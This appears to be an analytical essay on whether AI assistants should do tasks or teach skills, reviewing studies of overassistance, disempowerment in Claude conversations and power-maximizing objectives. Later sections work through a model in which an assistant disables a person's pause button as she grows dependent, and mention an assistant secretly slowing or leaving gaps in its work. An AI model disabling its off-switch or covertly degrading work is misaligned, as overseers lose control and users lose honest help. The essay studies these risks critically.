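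Much of the conflict between doing and teaching goes away if the same help can do both. The assistant might write the routine parts of the program and leave one function to the biologist. It might give a hint before a solution, or explain an error and let her fix it, and then offer less help as she improves. A clear explanation with a finished program is probably not enough to teach her. Bainbridge cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have to process its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display so good that they never had to think about it.

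Today's language models are poor at withholding help, at least in simulation. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four models act as teachers while a weaker model, as the student, worked through 1,500 problems in code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The teachers read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once per problem. They did so on 90% of problems, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, interrupted on 98% and 100% of the problems the student had solved correctly alone.

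The interruptions raised the student's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the problems where they occurred, but didn't reliably help with new problems that needed the same skill. Fifty people who played the teacher on a set of brain teasers interrupted less often and later than the models did, and tended to give hints where the models gave whole solutions. The student was a language model with the earlier exchange in its context, which is a rough stand-in for a person who has learned something, so the result is better evidence of how the teachers behaved than of what a human student would retain.

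When teachers saw the student's full reasoning and whether the answer was right, they almost never interrupted a student who would have succeeded. Better information about the learner made a large difference without any change to the models.

Other designs change how people ask for help. Participants who used *HelpCoach* (2026), a tool that guides requests for help during problem-solving, retained much more than a comparison group (a difference of 1.1 standard deviations), but their self-reported self-regulation improved no more than the other group's. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) is more cautious. Feedback that leads people to ask for fewer outright answers may preserve learning, but it is harder to get them to do better afterwards than people who never had AI.

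### Proximal State Nudging step by step

*Proximal State Nudging*, published in May 2026, presents an algorithm for teaching people while helping them with fast physical tasks such as driving. The method starts from ordinary shared control, in which an expert controller supplies a share $\alpha$ of the steering and the learner supplies the rest. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the controller does most of the steering, so the learner may do well and credit her own bad inputs for it.

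The algorithm first estimates how much the learner could gain from practicing in each situation, or state. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose "zone of proximal development" is the gap between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. The estimate, called learnability, is the same gap measured in expected task reward $R$:

$$\phi(s) \approx \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{from } s \text{, with help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{from } s \text{, alone}]$$

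The researchers collect attempts with and without assistance and train one small model to predict the reward in each case. They then rescale the difference between the two predictions to lie between 0 and 1. A bend scores low if the learner already takes it well alone or would crash even with assistance.

The algorithm then looks a few steps ahead. It samples several possible continuations $\tau$ and scores each by

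$$J(\tau) = w_1\,\bar\phi(\tau) + w_2\,R(\tau),$$

where $\bar\phi(\tau)$ is the average learnability of the states along the way. It takes the first step of the best continuation and repeats the process. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the exchange rate between learning and performance, and the researchers gave both the value 0.5. The general algorithm also reduces the expert's share to $\alpha(1-\phi)$ where learnability is high. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a learnability of 0.75, the expert's share drops to 0.2, so the learner can tell which results are her own.

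The learnability estimate does not measure learning directly. It shows where help makes a difference, which may be because the expert is doing something far beyond the learner. A state that is too hard for the learner gets a low score only if the learner would fail there even with help. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the estimate identifies good practice.

The first experiment used simulated learners in Lunar Lander, the game from the copilot studies. After 300 practice episodes, learners trained with the method scored higher and landed more often on their own than learners trained with three other kinds of assistance or with none. They also crashed much less during practice than learners with no help.

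Two experiments with people followed, each with 30 participants, mostly university students, divided equally among the new method, ordinary shared control and unassisted practice:

- **Racing.** Participants drove a simulated two-mile track, with two laps alone, two practice laps under their assigned method and two more laps alone. Lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with ordinary shared control. Unassisted practice improved them significantly more still. The new method did better than unassisted practice on smoothness and on similarity to an expert's driving, with fewer than half the collisions during practice.
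- **Parallel parking.** Participants made two attempts alone, four practice attempts, two more alone from a familiar starting angle and two from an unfamiliar one. The new method gave the largest improvements in time and collisions, but the strong statistical effects came mainly from the unfamiliar angle, where the gain was over seven times that from ordinary shared control. It led to fewer practice collisions than unassisted practice and more than ordinary shared control.

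The racing result shows the trade-off most clearly. People who wanted faster laps learned most by driving alone and crashing more. The parking study shows less about the trade-off because the researchers held the task reward constant, so the planner chose starting positions for learnability alone. The factors of five and seven also need care because they are ratios of gains, so a small gain in the comparison group makes them large.

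The studies had ten people per group and sessions of about an hour, and they show short-term learning by novices. They don't test whether the skill lasts. No participant had an established skill to lose, although the paper's subtitle is *Reducing Skill Atrophy from AI Assistance*. In both studies with people, the learnability estimates came from other novices, and the planner did not update them as an individual improved.

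The researchers suggest extending the method to AI-assisted coding, where the assistant could vary its help from a single token to a whole function. Two of the method's inputs would be hard to supply for the biologist. The planner needs a task reward, so it has to know what she is trying to do, but an empowerment-maximizing assistant is supposed to work without knowing that. Someone must also choose the weights, and although equal weights are reasonable for an experiment, they don't establish how much of today's work a future skill is worth.

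### Handing tasks back to people

An assistant that steers a car towards instructive bends is teaching within a single task. Over weeks of office work, it could instead choose which tasks the person does. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that suggestion would be "laughable".

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose an updated version for AI agents that divide large jobs among other agents and people. To maintain people's skills, the system would occasionally give them tasks it would normally give to an AI, at some loss of efficiency. It could also ask human experts to justify their judgments, or to describe in advance how a plan might fail. For junior staff, the system would track each person's progress and assign tasks just beyond their current ability. AI agents would share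 the work at first, supplying templates and partial solutions, and withdraw as the person improved.

The paper does not report a test of this proposal or specify how many tasks to hand back. Suppose the biologist has learned to write in an hour what the assistant writes in a minute. Reserving one program in ten for her would add about six minutes per program on average, which seems acceptable, but nobody has shown that this would be enough for her to keep the skill. Routine work is the natural place to practice because mistakes there do the least harm, but the fallback argument concerns rare and serious failures. Bainbridge's answer was to train people for those failures on simulators and to teach general strategies, since no one can rehearse an unforeseen fault.

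Some institutions already use simpler measures of this kind. Singh and colleagues mention AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases a person must handle before getting access to AI, and rules that make people commit to a judgment before consulting it. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

### People who only want the job done

All of this invites the charge of paternalism, or overriding a person's choices for her own good. A goal-agnostic assistant cannot represent that the biologist finds programming dull. It counts programming ability as power for anyone, so it might press a lesson on someone who has a deadline tonight or retires in a month. Including her other skills in the model would help, because the objective could then also count how an afternoon in the laboratory makes her a better biologist. But it would still compare only kinds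 of power, and she may simply want to go home.

An assistant rewarded for its user's future competence might also teach her without telling her, by working slowly on purpose or leaving gaps in a program that she has to fill. Many people would accept the deliberate inefficiencies that Tomašev and colleagues describe if they had agreed to them, but most would be annoyed to discover them later.

Doing everything for people can also be an imposition. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

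The obvious reply is to make the lesson optional. The assistant can write the program and offer to show her how it works, or ask beforehand whether she wants the program or the lesson. Either way, she loses only a moment, and the assistant doesn't have to guess whether she cares about programming.

The trouble comes when she declines every time. Poulidis and colleagues studied something close to this in a 12-week online chess course for 216 chess club members, described in Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026). All the students played against a computer opponent at their own level and received automatic tips at critical positions. One group could also ask the program to reveal the move, according to the *Research platform overview* on one author's website. That group improved by 30% and the other by 64%, Knowledge at Wharton reports. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the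 students who could ask for moves knew they were relying on the help too much, yet used it more and more as the weeks went by.

These students had signed up to get better at chess, so the help they chose worked against something they wanted. The biologist may not want to get better at programming. If she doesn't, asking for the program every time is a good use of an assistant, and the chess result is no reason to stop her. But an assistant that sees only that she keeps declining lessons can't tell whether she doesn't want the skill or wants it and keeps putting it off. To find out, it would have to go back to guessing her goals.

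Her refusals may also be poorly informed. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. Someone who thinks she understands her programs has little reason to accept a lesson on them. If she gets out of practice, the same lesson takes longer next year, so she has more reason to decline each time.

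A more promising version of the reply is to ask her less often. In *Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2025), two learners (13%) worried they might lack the self-discipline to control their own help, and four (27%) did not want to decide every time. One HelpCoach user valued it for helping to "keep the boundary of fighting our urges to still learn". The biologist could set such a boundary herself by telling the assistant, on a quiet day, to leave the loops to her until the end of the month.

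She would choose the rule herself, which answers most of the charge of paternalism. But she must be able to suspend it for deadlines, and on a busy day she may suspend it for convenience, just as she would have declined the lesson without the rule. She also has to say which skills it covers, and a beginner will have trouble knowing which parts of programming she will later wish she had learned.

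## The case for protecting only some skills

Someone who wants to keep a few skills and hand over the rest has to know which ones matter, which is hard for a beginner to judge. One proposal holds that losing a skill reduces a person's power only if she needed it to see her situation accurately, to know what she values, or to act on those values. An assistant built this way would write most of the biologist's programs and teach her only when she needed the lesson for one of those three purposes.

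The proposal comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations with the AI assistant Claude. At the time of the study, Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Empowerment within a situation

Sharma and colleagues define empowerment through its opposite. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
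- her value judgments are inauthentic, meaning that they don't reflect her own values;
- her actions, or actions that others take for her, don't fit her values.

An AI disempowers someone to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. By values, the researchers mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, and they think each person has to discover her own. The definition doesn't depend on how many options she has, so a prisoner who understands his circumstances and acts on his own values can be empowered within his situation, while a deceived millionaire may not be.

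The researchers' main example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might push her, without her noticing, to rank economic needs above the environment. Or she might be short of time and let it draft her public comment, which then misstates her position. She could still have written the comment herself, so the researchers say disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities.

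Losing a skill therefore doesn't always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues don't count someone as less empowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. They would count the loss only if the skill was "integral to" perceiving accurately, sensing what matters to her, or acting on it.

The example depends on the GPS working. If the receiver fails in mid-ocean, the sailor no longer knows where she is, and reading the stars is integral to accurate perception again. Whether a skill passes the test therefore depends on which tools will be available when she needs it. The emphasis on outcomes also makes it unclear when the loss occurs. Bainbridge's plant operator, who has forgotten how to run the process by hand, has accurate beliefs and does what he means to do until the automation fails. A definition based only on outcomes would count no loss before then, although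 he lost the ability to cope years earlier.

### What 1.5 million conversations can show

The researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether an exchange could distort someone's beliefs or whether the person was handing over moral judgments or value-laden decisions. One AI model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

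Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% is 76,000 of them.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

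The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written for her. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgments. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so, and most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them.

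None of these rates measures whether the biologist is losing her ability to program. The rating scale for actions places help with low-stakes or technical tasks under "none", so an assistant could write every program she needs for a year without raising the rate. More importantly, the study examined each conversation in isolation, while detecting gradual skill loss requires comparing what the same person can do alone at times months apart. The researchers did rate signs of dependence, including distress about message limits, but a person can lose a skill without showing these signs or show them while remaining capable.

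A further analysis of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations found that disempowerment potential rose from late 2024 to late 2025. It still didn't follow individuals, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues call for randomized trials and for research that follows people across sessions.

The ratings show that user approval is a poor guard against disempowerment. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed. An assistant trained only to please its users would have little reason to protect the skills that matter on this view.

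### What the freed time is for

Some writers go further and claim that giving up technical skills can help people develop better judgment. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, observes that scholars had largely stopped worrying about deskilling because computers seemed to raise skills as often as they lowered them. For example, office workers who no longer had to file, copy and collate could move to more demanding work. She treats a technology's effect as an empirical matter that depends on how people use it.

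Vallor is concerned with moral skills. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Vallor argues that people become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with guidance from someone already honest, and that the ethical use of force also takes practice. If autonomous weapons take over the situations in which soldiers would get that practice, they may never develop the skill, even if a human still supervises the weapon. The time a machine frees is therefore a benefit only if people still get the practice they need to develop judgment.

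The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, is more hopeful, proposing that automating some moral tasks will free people for the most morally demanding parts of their personal relationships. It outlines what the researchers intend to argue and includes no measurements.

Wood and Rebera give the most detailed account of how delegation might protect judgment, in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They treat judgment as a limited supply that runs down with use and recovers with rest. A commander facing threats on several fronts might let an autonomous system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think clearly about the decisions she still makes herself.

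Under their conditions, the biologist should normally not use a system whose workings nobody can inspect. She should delegate only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the critical decisions, and only after considering simpler systems and human subordinates. They imagine a meter of remaining judgment that runs from 100 to 0. Anyone who ends the day well above 0 after delegating a task delegated too soon. By this standard, the biologist should write her own program on a slow afternoon but delegate it the night before a grant deadline.

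Wood and Rebera offer less support for handing over technical skills than their theme suggests. They say only that attention to character and judgment "may" turn a loss of technical skill into a gain in humanistic skills, and they report no test of this. The biologist might spend a free afternoon thinking harder about her experiment or answering email. Vallor (2017) sets a higher standard in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, holding that the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's moral and intellectual growth. An assistant that met this standard would have to take into account how the biologist spent her afternoon, which raises the objection of paternalism again.

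### Handing over the decisions

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, thinks that delegation threatens judgment itself, even if the AI is benevolent. He starts with AI that makes better decisions than people do in most areas of life. People who insist on deciding for themselves then get worse results, so more and more of them stop. He compares skills to muscles and argues that the ability to decide weakens as people use it less. Institutions also come to prefer the AI's decisions, which makes it hard to go back.

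He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's affairs for that person's own good. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years while she kept performing.

Krook, like Sharma and colleagues, would want the biologist to keep making important decisions herself, but for different reasons. Suppose an AI always made the choices that fit her values, and she fully understood her situation. She would not be disempowered under the three-part definition. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not a problem in itself, though they warn that an AI may substitute its own values for the user's. Krook would say that she had lost nearly everything that mattered, because he considers the loss of autonomy a harm that no reward can make up for. No study of outcomes could settle this disagreement, since the outcomes in the example are already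 ideal.

His claim that the ability to decide will weaken can be tested, but he supports it mostly with analogies and surveys. In one survey he cites, of 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. These are self-reports of effort while using AI, so they don't show that the workers had become less able to think without it.

Whether anyone can list the skills that are safe for the biologist to lose depends on whether deciding is one general ability or many separate ones. If it is one, letting an assistant choose her dinner and holidays might leave her worse at choosing a treatment. Krook compares judgment to a muscle, which suggests exercising it, while Wood and Rebera treat it as a limited supply, which suggests saving it. Both could be right over different periods, because leaving a decision to a machine may keep her fresh this evening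 and leave her less practiced in ten years. Wood and Rebera partly accept this, since they say experienced commanders use up less judgment than novices on the same decision.

### Testing the line on three skills

*Long division* doesn't need protecting as long as people keep a rough sense of how large an answer should be without it. Someone who forgets the written procedure and uses a calculator can still have accurate beliefs, and the procedure has nothing to do with her values. But suppose she wants to divide 6,300 by 42 and types an extra zero after 6,300, so the calculator gives 1,500. She will notice the mistake if she can see that 6,000 divided by 40 is 150. Otherwise, she will believe something false about her budget or a drug dose. Whether people keep this sense without learning long division depends on how they learn arithmetic, which the definition doesn't cover.

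Whether the test protects *debugging* depends on who relies on the code. Suppose the biologist's program treats a missing measurement as zero. Readings of 10, 12 and 14 average 12, but the false zero lowers the average to 9, and she may publish an effect that doesn't exist. Here the ability to find the fault is integral to accurate perception, and she has to answer for the paper. If the program only sorts her holiday photographs, the same ability hardly matters. The test therefore protects the skill for one purpose and not the other, although she can't keep it for only one of them.

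She might also catch the false zero without being able to debug, by checking a few averages by hand or asking a colleague to check. In that case debugging is useful but perhaps not integral. The definition doesn't specify how good the alternatives must be before a skill stops being integral, and most practical disputes about what to teach her would depend on that. The conversation study helps little here because its screening step removed purely technical use.

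*Weighing a medical decision* is the clearest case for protection. Suppose a patient has a slow-growing tumor and can have an operation or regular monitoring. She needs accurate beliefs, including whether a treatment that "halves the risk" cuts it from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. She also needs to know how much she minds side effects compared with months of worry, and to choose based on both. An AI can find the trials and do the arithmetic without weakening any skill she needs to keep, as long as she understands the result. She can also follow her doctor's advice, since Sharma and colleagues accept deference that leads to choices in line with her values.

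She may face a decision like this about a tumor only two or three times in her life, which isn't enough practice to maintain the skill. She must have developed it beforehand on smaller decisions, many of which look safe to hand over when considered one at a time. Krook's worry seems strongest here, and the proposal still lacks the evidence it most needs on this point.

### Counting options or weighing them

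If the biologist can write any of eight programs on her own and can choose among eight treatments, an objective that counts attainable outcomes, whether in bits or by Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment measure, gives her 3 bits for each ability. Forgetting how to program therefore counts as the same loss as no longer being able to choose a treatment. Under Sharma and colleagues' test, losing the choice of treatment would be serious, but forgetting how to program would not count as a loss unless something she believes or values depends on those programs.

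The two approaches also treat influence on her goals differently. Suppose an AI talks her out of the treatment she would have wanted, but she can still have any of the eight by asking. Her choice still determines the outcome, so she keeps her 3 bits, even though her value judgment is no longer her own. A measure that counts outcomes is more likely to detect false beliefs than this kind of influence, if it models her mistakes, because a misinformed person reaches her goals less often.

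Weighing options by a person's values works better for the case of the family that decides to have a child. Under the three-part definition, that family has fewer options but has lost no power.

But the assistant then has to know much more about her. It must know which program's results she will publish, and it can ask her that. It must also know what she values, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe even with the full transcripts. Learning her values is harder if an AI has already influenced her, because her own account of them may reflect that influence.

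Her values can also change without any interference. At 30 she may see programming as a chore, and at 45 she may want to leave the laboratory and build scientific software. An AI that protected only the skills serving her values at 30 would have let her programming skills lapse, while one that also counted outcomes she didn't want at the time would have had a reason to preserve them.

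## The case for letting expected long-run power decide

An assistant cannot know what the biologist will want at 45, but it can try to forecast how much she will be able to do, then and in the meantime. On a fourth view, that forecast should decide whether the assistant teaches her or writes the program for her. The assistant estimates the power each choice would give her, today and later, and picks the one with the higher total. If she retires in a month, that will probably mean writing the program. If she has decades of measurements ahead and may have to sort some of them alone, it may mean the lesson.

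People who favor doing the task and people who favor teaching would then disagree mostly about facts, such as how quickly she learns and how often she will work alone. They would still need to agree on how to add up power over time, for which Heitzig and Potham make a detailed proposal. The August 2026 version of their objective builds up from a single goal.

### From one goal to a person's power

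In their model, a goal is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained, such as all the states in which the measurements are sorted. For each possible goal $g$, the assistant estimates the person's capability, which is a discounted chance of attaining it:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in state } s \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

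Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the next one, and the capability is zero if the process ends with the goal unmet. The factor $\gamma_h$, between 0 and 1, determines how much a delay reduces the person's capability. If she is certain to attain a goal in $n$ steps, her capability for it is $\gamma_h^n$. Suppose a step is a minute and $\gamma_h = 0.99$. Her capability for obtaining a program is 0.99 if the assistant is certain to deliver it in one minute, and about 0.55 if she is certain to write it herself in an hour.

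The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers what may happen next, given the assistant's own behavior and a model of what the person does when she has that goal. Capability therefore includes the assistant's help whenever help is there. The next formula combines the capabilities for all the goals she might have:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so a reliable outcome counts for more than several doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2, partly for reasons of symmetry. With four possible outcomes, a person has 2 bits if she controls which one happens and −2 bits if it is pure chance.

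Skill affects power through the capabilities. Suppose the biologist works alone on four goals, and ignore delays. If she attains whichever goal she picks 90% of the time, her power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.9^2)$, or about 1.7 bits. If she succeeds half the time, it is $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits, the same as if one outcome were certain whatever she did. Practice that takes her from 50% to 90% therefore adds about 1.7 bits on a day when she works alone. On a day when the assistant reliably supplies whatever she asks for, she has 2 bits with or without the practice.

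The exponent also affects which skills are worth teaching. Raising her success rate on one goal from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the sum inside the logarithm, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. The objective therefore favours improving what she already does fairly well. The first hours of teaching a new skill will look nearly worthless unless the assistant looks far enough ahead to count the gains from later hours.

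### Bad days count for more

To combine several people's power, the objective gives each person a penalty of $2^{-\xi I}$, which shrinks as their power grows. With $\xi = 1$, the penalty is 1/8 for someone with 3 bits, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit and 1 for someone with none. If an assistant could add one bit to either a beginner with 1 bit or an expert with 3, it would choose the beginner, because the penalty would fall by 1/4 instead of 1/16. It also could not justify taking one person's last bit by making one other person more powerful, if both started at 1 bit.

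For a single person with $\xi = 1$, present power $P$ is simply $I$. The objective then adds up the penalties over time, writing $P_k$ for her power $k$ steps from now:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, 2^{-\eta P_k}\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the horizon and is separate from $\gamma_h$. The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the objective resists uneven power over time. (The full formula has a further exponent for aversion to uncertainty, here set to 1.)

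If $\eta = 1$ and we ignore discounting over a few days, two days at 2 bits each have a combined penalty of 1/2. A day at 3 bits and a day at 1 bit have the same total number of bits but a larger combined penalty of 5/8. One day at 0 bits has the same penalty as eight days at 3 bits.

This favors the biologist keeping some skill of her own, because she is likely to be weakest on days without the assistant. If she can write two programs alone instead of one, the penalty for each of those days drops from 1 to 1/2.

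Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms for adding power over time allow only three kinds of formula, including a plain discounted sum of bits. They choose the one that gives bad days extra weight because they want the robot to even out power over time. Under the plain sum, a day at 6 bits and a day at 0 would be as good as two days at 3, so there would be less reason to prepare her for the assistant's absence.

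Finally, the robot favors the action with the higher score but doesn't always choose it. A parameter $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it favors that action. At $\beta_r = 5$, if writing the program scores a tenth of a bit higher than teaching, the robot writes it about 59% of the time. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximized the measure could damage those aspects.

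### What the proofs cover

Some of the proofs in the 2026 paper derive the formulas from axioms, and the rest work out what a robot would do in small invented situations. Two of these situations involve a person who makes mistakes.

In the first example, the robot decides how many options to offer a person whose reliability in choosing is again given by $\beta$. With $\zeta = 2$, the best number is about $e^\beta - 1$, which is six at $\beta = 2$ and 19 at $\beta = 3$. In the second, the robot decides how many times to ask her to confirm an order. If she errs 10% of the time and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, it asks once, which raises her capability for each goal from about 0.89 to 0.96.

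An assistant can therefore work around weak judgment by shortening the menu or double-checking the person's choice. Both proofs hold her reliability fixed, so the assistant cannot improve it. But the formula shows what a lesson could be worth if practice raised $\beta$. The best menu gives her about 1.1 bits at $\beta = 2$ and about 2.4 bits at $\beta = 3$.

Heitzig and Potham offer only an intuition that their AI would teach people skills. They make a stronger claim about behaviors such as following instructions openly and asking for confirmation, which they "hypothesize" from their results. Getting the AI to reduce people's dependence on it would, they say, need "additional tweaks" to the objective. The paper reports no experiments and leaves empirical validation to a companion paper.

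### The key and the door

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* reports the existing experiment, which used an earlier set of formulas of the same general form. A simulated person and a robot share a small grid, and a locked door that the person cannot open stands between her and the square she wants to reach. The robot doesn't know which square that is, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. The robot learned by trial and error, with both discount factors set to 0.99.

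In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, carry it to the door, unlock the door and then move out of the way. Nobody had rewarded it for any of these steps. It learned them because opening the door let the person reach a new part of the grid, which raised her measured power.

The robot does the task in this experiment, but the setup gave it no reason to teach instead. In a first phase, the simulated person learned to walk towards any given square. The researchers then froze her behavior during the robot's training, so the robot could not teach her anything. She could not have used the key in any case.

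Unlocking the door also left her no more dependent than before, since she can walk through it without help. Writing her a new program every week does make her dependent, because she has to come back for each one. An experiment that bears on the choice between teaching and doing would need a person who can learn to use a key, more than one locked door, and some rounds without the robot.

### The pause button

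A person who can do little without her assistant loses a great deal when she switches it off. An assistant that maximizes her power will count that loss, and it may conclude that she shouldn't be able to switch it off.

Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that can enable or disable two buttons. One lets a person pause and unpause the robot, and the other destroys it permanently. A working pause button gives her one more thing to choose, which is worth one unit of power in the model. While the robot is out of action, her power over everything else falls from $y$ to $x$, a loss of $d = y - x$. The robot assumes that at each step she will have it paused with probability $p$, regardless of the previous step, so $p$ is also roughly the share of time it spends paused.

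When $x$ and $y$ are both large, the robot leaves the pause button enabled if

$$p\,\gamma\,d < 1.$$

The left side is the expected loss from a pause one step ahead, and the right side is the gain from having the button. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot accepts being paused up to about half the time if $d = 2$, and up to about a tenth of the time if $d = 10$. A numerical check in the paper with $y = 100$ and $x = 90$ gives a limit of roughly 1/11, close to the approximation. The robot is much less willing to enable the destroy button because the loss is permanent. Under the approximation, with $d = 10$ and a pause on one step in twenty, the robot enables it only if she would press it less than about once in a thousand steps.

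There is a problem with the units. The proposition measures $x$ and $y$ in bits, but the algebra in its proof fits numbers of attainable goals, which is how *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* had measured them in the same game. If $d$ really is in bits, the objective's own formulas lead to a different condition:

$$p\,\gamma < \frac{2^{a} - 1}{2^{a d} - 1}, \qquad a = \xi\eta$$

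With $a = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit on $p$ is about 0.34 for $d = 2$ and 0.001 for $d = 10$. The second figure is so low because ten bits is a thousandfold difference in the number of goals she can attain. In either unit, the more she loses without the robot, the fewer pauses it will tolerate.

Heitzig and Potham keep $x$ constant and don't discuss skill here. But $x$ is what the person can do alone, so losing a skill lowers $x$ and raises $d$. Suppose the assistant can write any of eight programs for the biologist, which gives her 3 bits, and she can write two of them alone, which gives her 1 bit. Then $d$ is 2 bits. She pauses the assistant one day in five to work undisturbed, and at that rate it leaves the button enabled. After a year of relying on it, she can write only one program alone. Now $d$ is 3 bits and the limit on $p$ is about 0.14, so if she still pauses the assistant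 one day in five, it disables the button.

Disabling the button would also remove the assistant's reason to preserve her skill. Once it expects never to be paused, its forecast no longer depends on what she can do without it, so further decline in her skill doesn't lower the forecast. Her reliance might also have the opposite effect if it led her to pause the assistant less often, since a lower $p$ favors leaving the button enabled.

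The objective ranks some outcomes above this one. In the penalty units used above, the penalty for an unskilled biologist with no pause button is 0.125 a day. If lessons enabled her to write four programs alone and the button stayed on, the penalty would be about 0.075 a day, even with a pause one day in five. A robot that could teach her while adding only a modest penalty would therefore do so and stay pausable. But it can only compare the two outcomes if its model includes a rule for how she learns. A robot that treats her skill as fixed would compare a weak user who can pause it with a weak user who can't, and choose the second.

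The obvious remedy is to put the button out of the assistant's reach. That protects the person's control and also changes the assistant's incentives, because the assistant must then expect pauses whatever it does. Its only way to make them less harmful is to leave her better prepared.

### Planning for its own failure

A pause button that the assistant can't disable helps only if the person uses it or is likely to. The failure rate $\delta$ that Heitzig and Potham suggest in an appendix is more general, because it makes the assistant plan for its own absence whether or not anyone would pause it. The failures can be temporary or permanent. The designers would add them in a layer around the assistant's learned model of the world, so the assistant wouldn't need to have seen itself fail.

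They ask for $\delta > 1 - \gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the chance of failure must be more than 1% per step. They don't explain the threshold, but if the failure is permanent, it means that the robot's expected working life, $1/\delta$ steps, is shorter than its horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The robot therefore expects to be gone for a good part of the future it plans for. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a company that expects to run an assistant for ten years could still meet the threshold by building it to plan as though it would probably be gone within two.

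The early version of the appendix said that this "will prevent" policies that make people depend too much on the robot, but the 2026 version says that it "should". The change is sensible, since neither paper tests the idea or proves that it works.

Whether the assumption leads to teaching again depends on the model of the person. If the model treats her skill as fixed, the robot can still prepare for its absence by leaving behind things that work without it. It could save the biologist's program with clear instructions, or write one program general enough to handle next year's measurements. This kind of help may be better than teaching for someone with no interest in programming.

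A second safeguard deals with a robot that turns against the person. The designers add a marker to the state of the world for whether the robot is corrupted, and a small chance at each step that it becomes permanently corrupted. After corruption, the calculation reverses the sign of the person's power, so the robot plans for a future self that would try to reduce that power. The paper's conclusion also mentions a third kind of failure, in which the robot acts at random.

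These failures call for different skills. If the assistant stops working, the biologist needs to be able to write programs, or at least run the ones she has. If it sabotages her work, she first has to notice, and to do that she must be able to test and read code. An objective that considered only breakdowns might not prepare her for sabotage.

### Bringing her wishes back in

An assistant that maximizes people's long-run power can still push lessons on someone who doesn't want them. Heitzig and Potham sketch two ways to combine their objective with what a person wants.

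One option is to stop counting all goals equally. The assistant would begin with no idea of the biologist's goals and then shift weight towards the ones her behavior suggests. If she always asks for the program and never for an explanation, goals that need programming skill would gradually count for less. The designers could also set how fast the assistant forgets. If old evidence fades, some weight returns to goals she has shown no interest in, so the assistant keeps a reason to preserve skills she may want at 45. If it learns fast and never forgets, it becomes an ordinary assistant that infers a goal and serves it, and it makes the errors that come with guessing.

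The other is to use long-run power as a limit. The assistant would do what the person asks, provided her expected long-run power doesn't fall below the level she would have if today's power continued. It could write the biologist's programs every day until it forecast that her fading skill would leave her with less power than she has now. This helps protect people from losing skills they already have, but it does much less for a beginner. If she never learns to program, her power stays the same and the limit is never breached. Heitzig and Potham also note that some limits of this kind may be impossible to satisfy, for instance if her power is going to fall whatever the assistant does.

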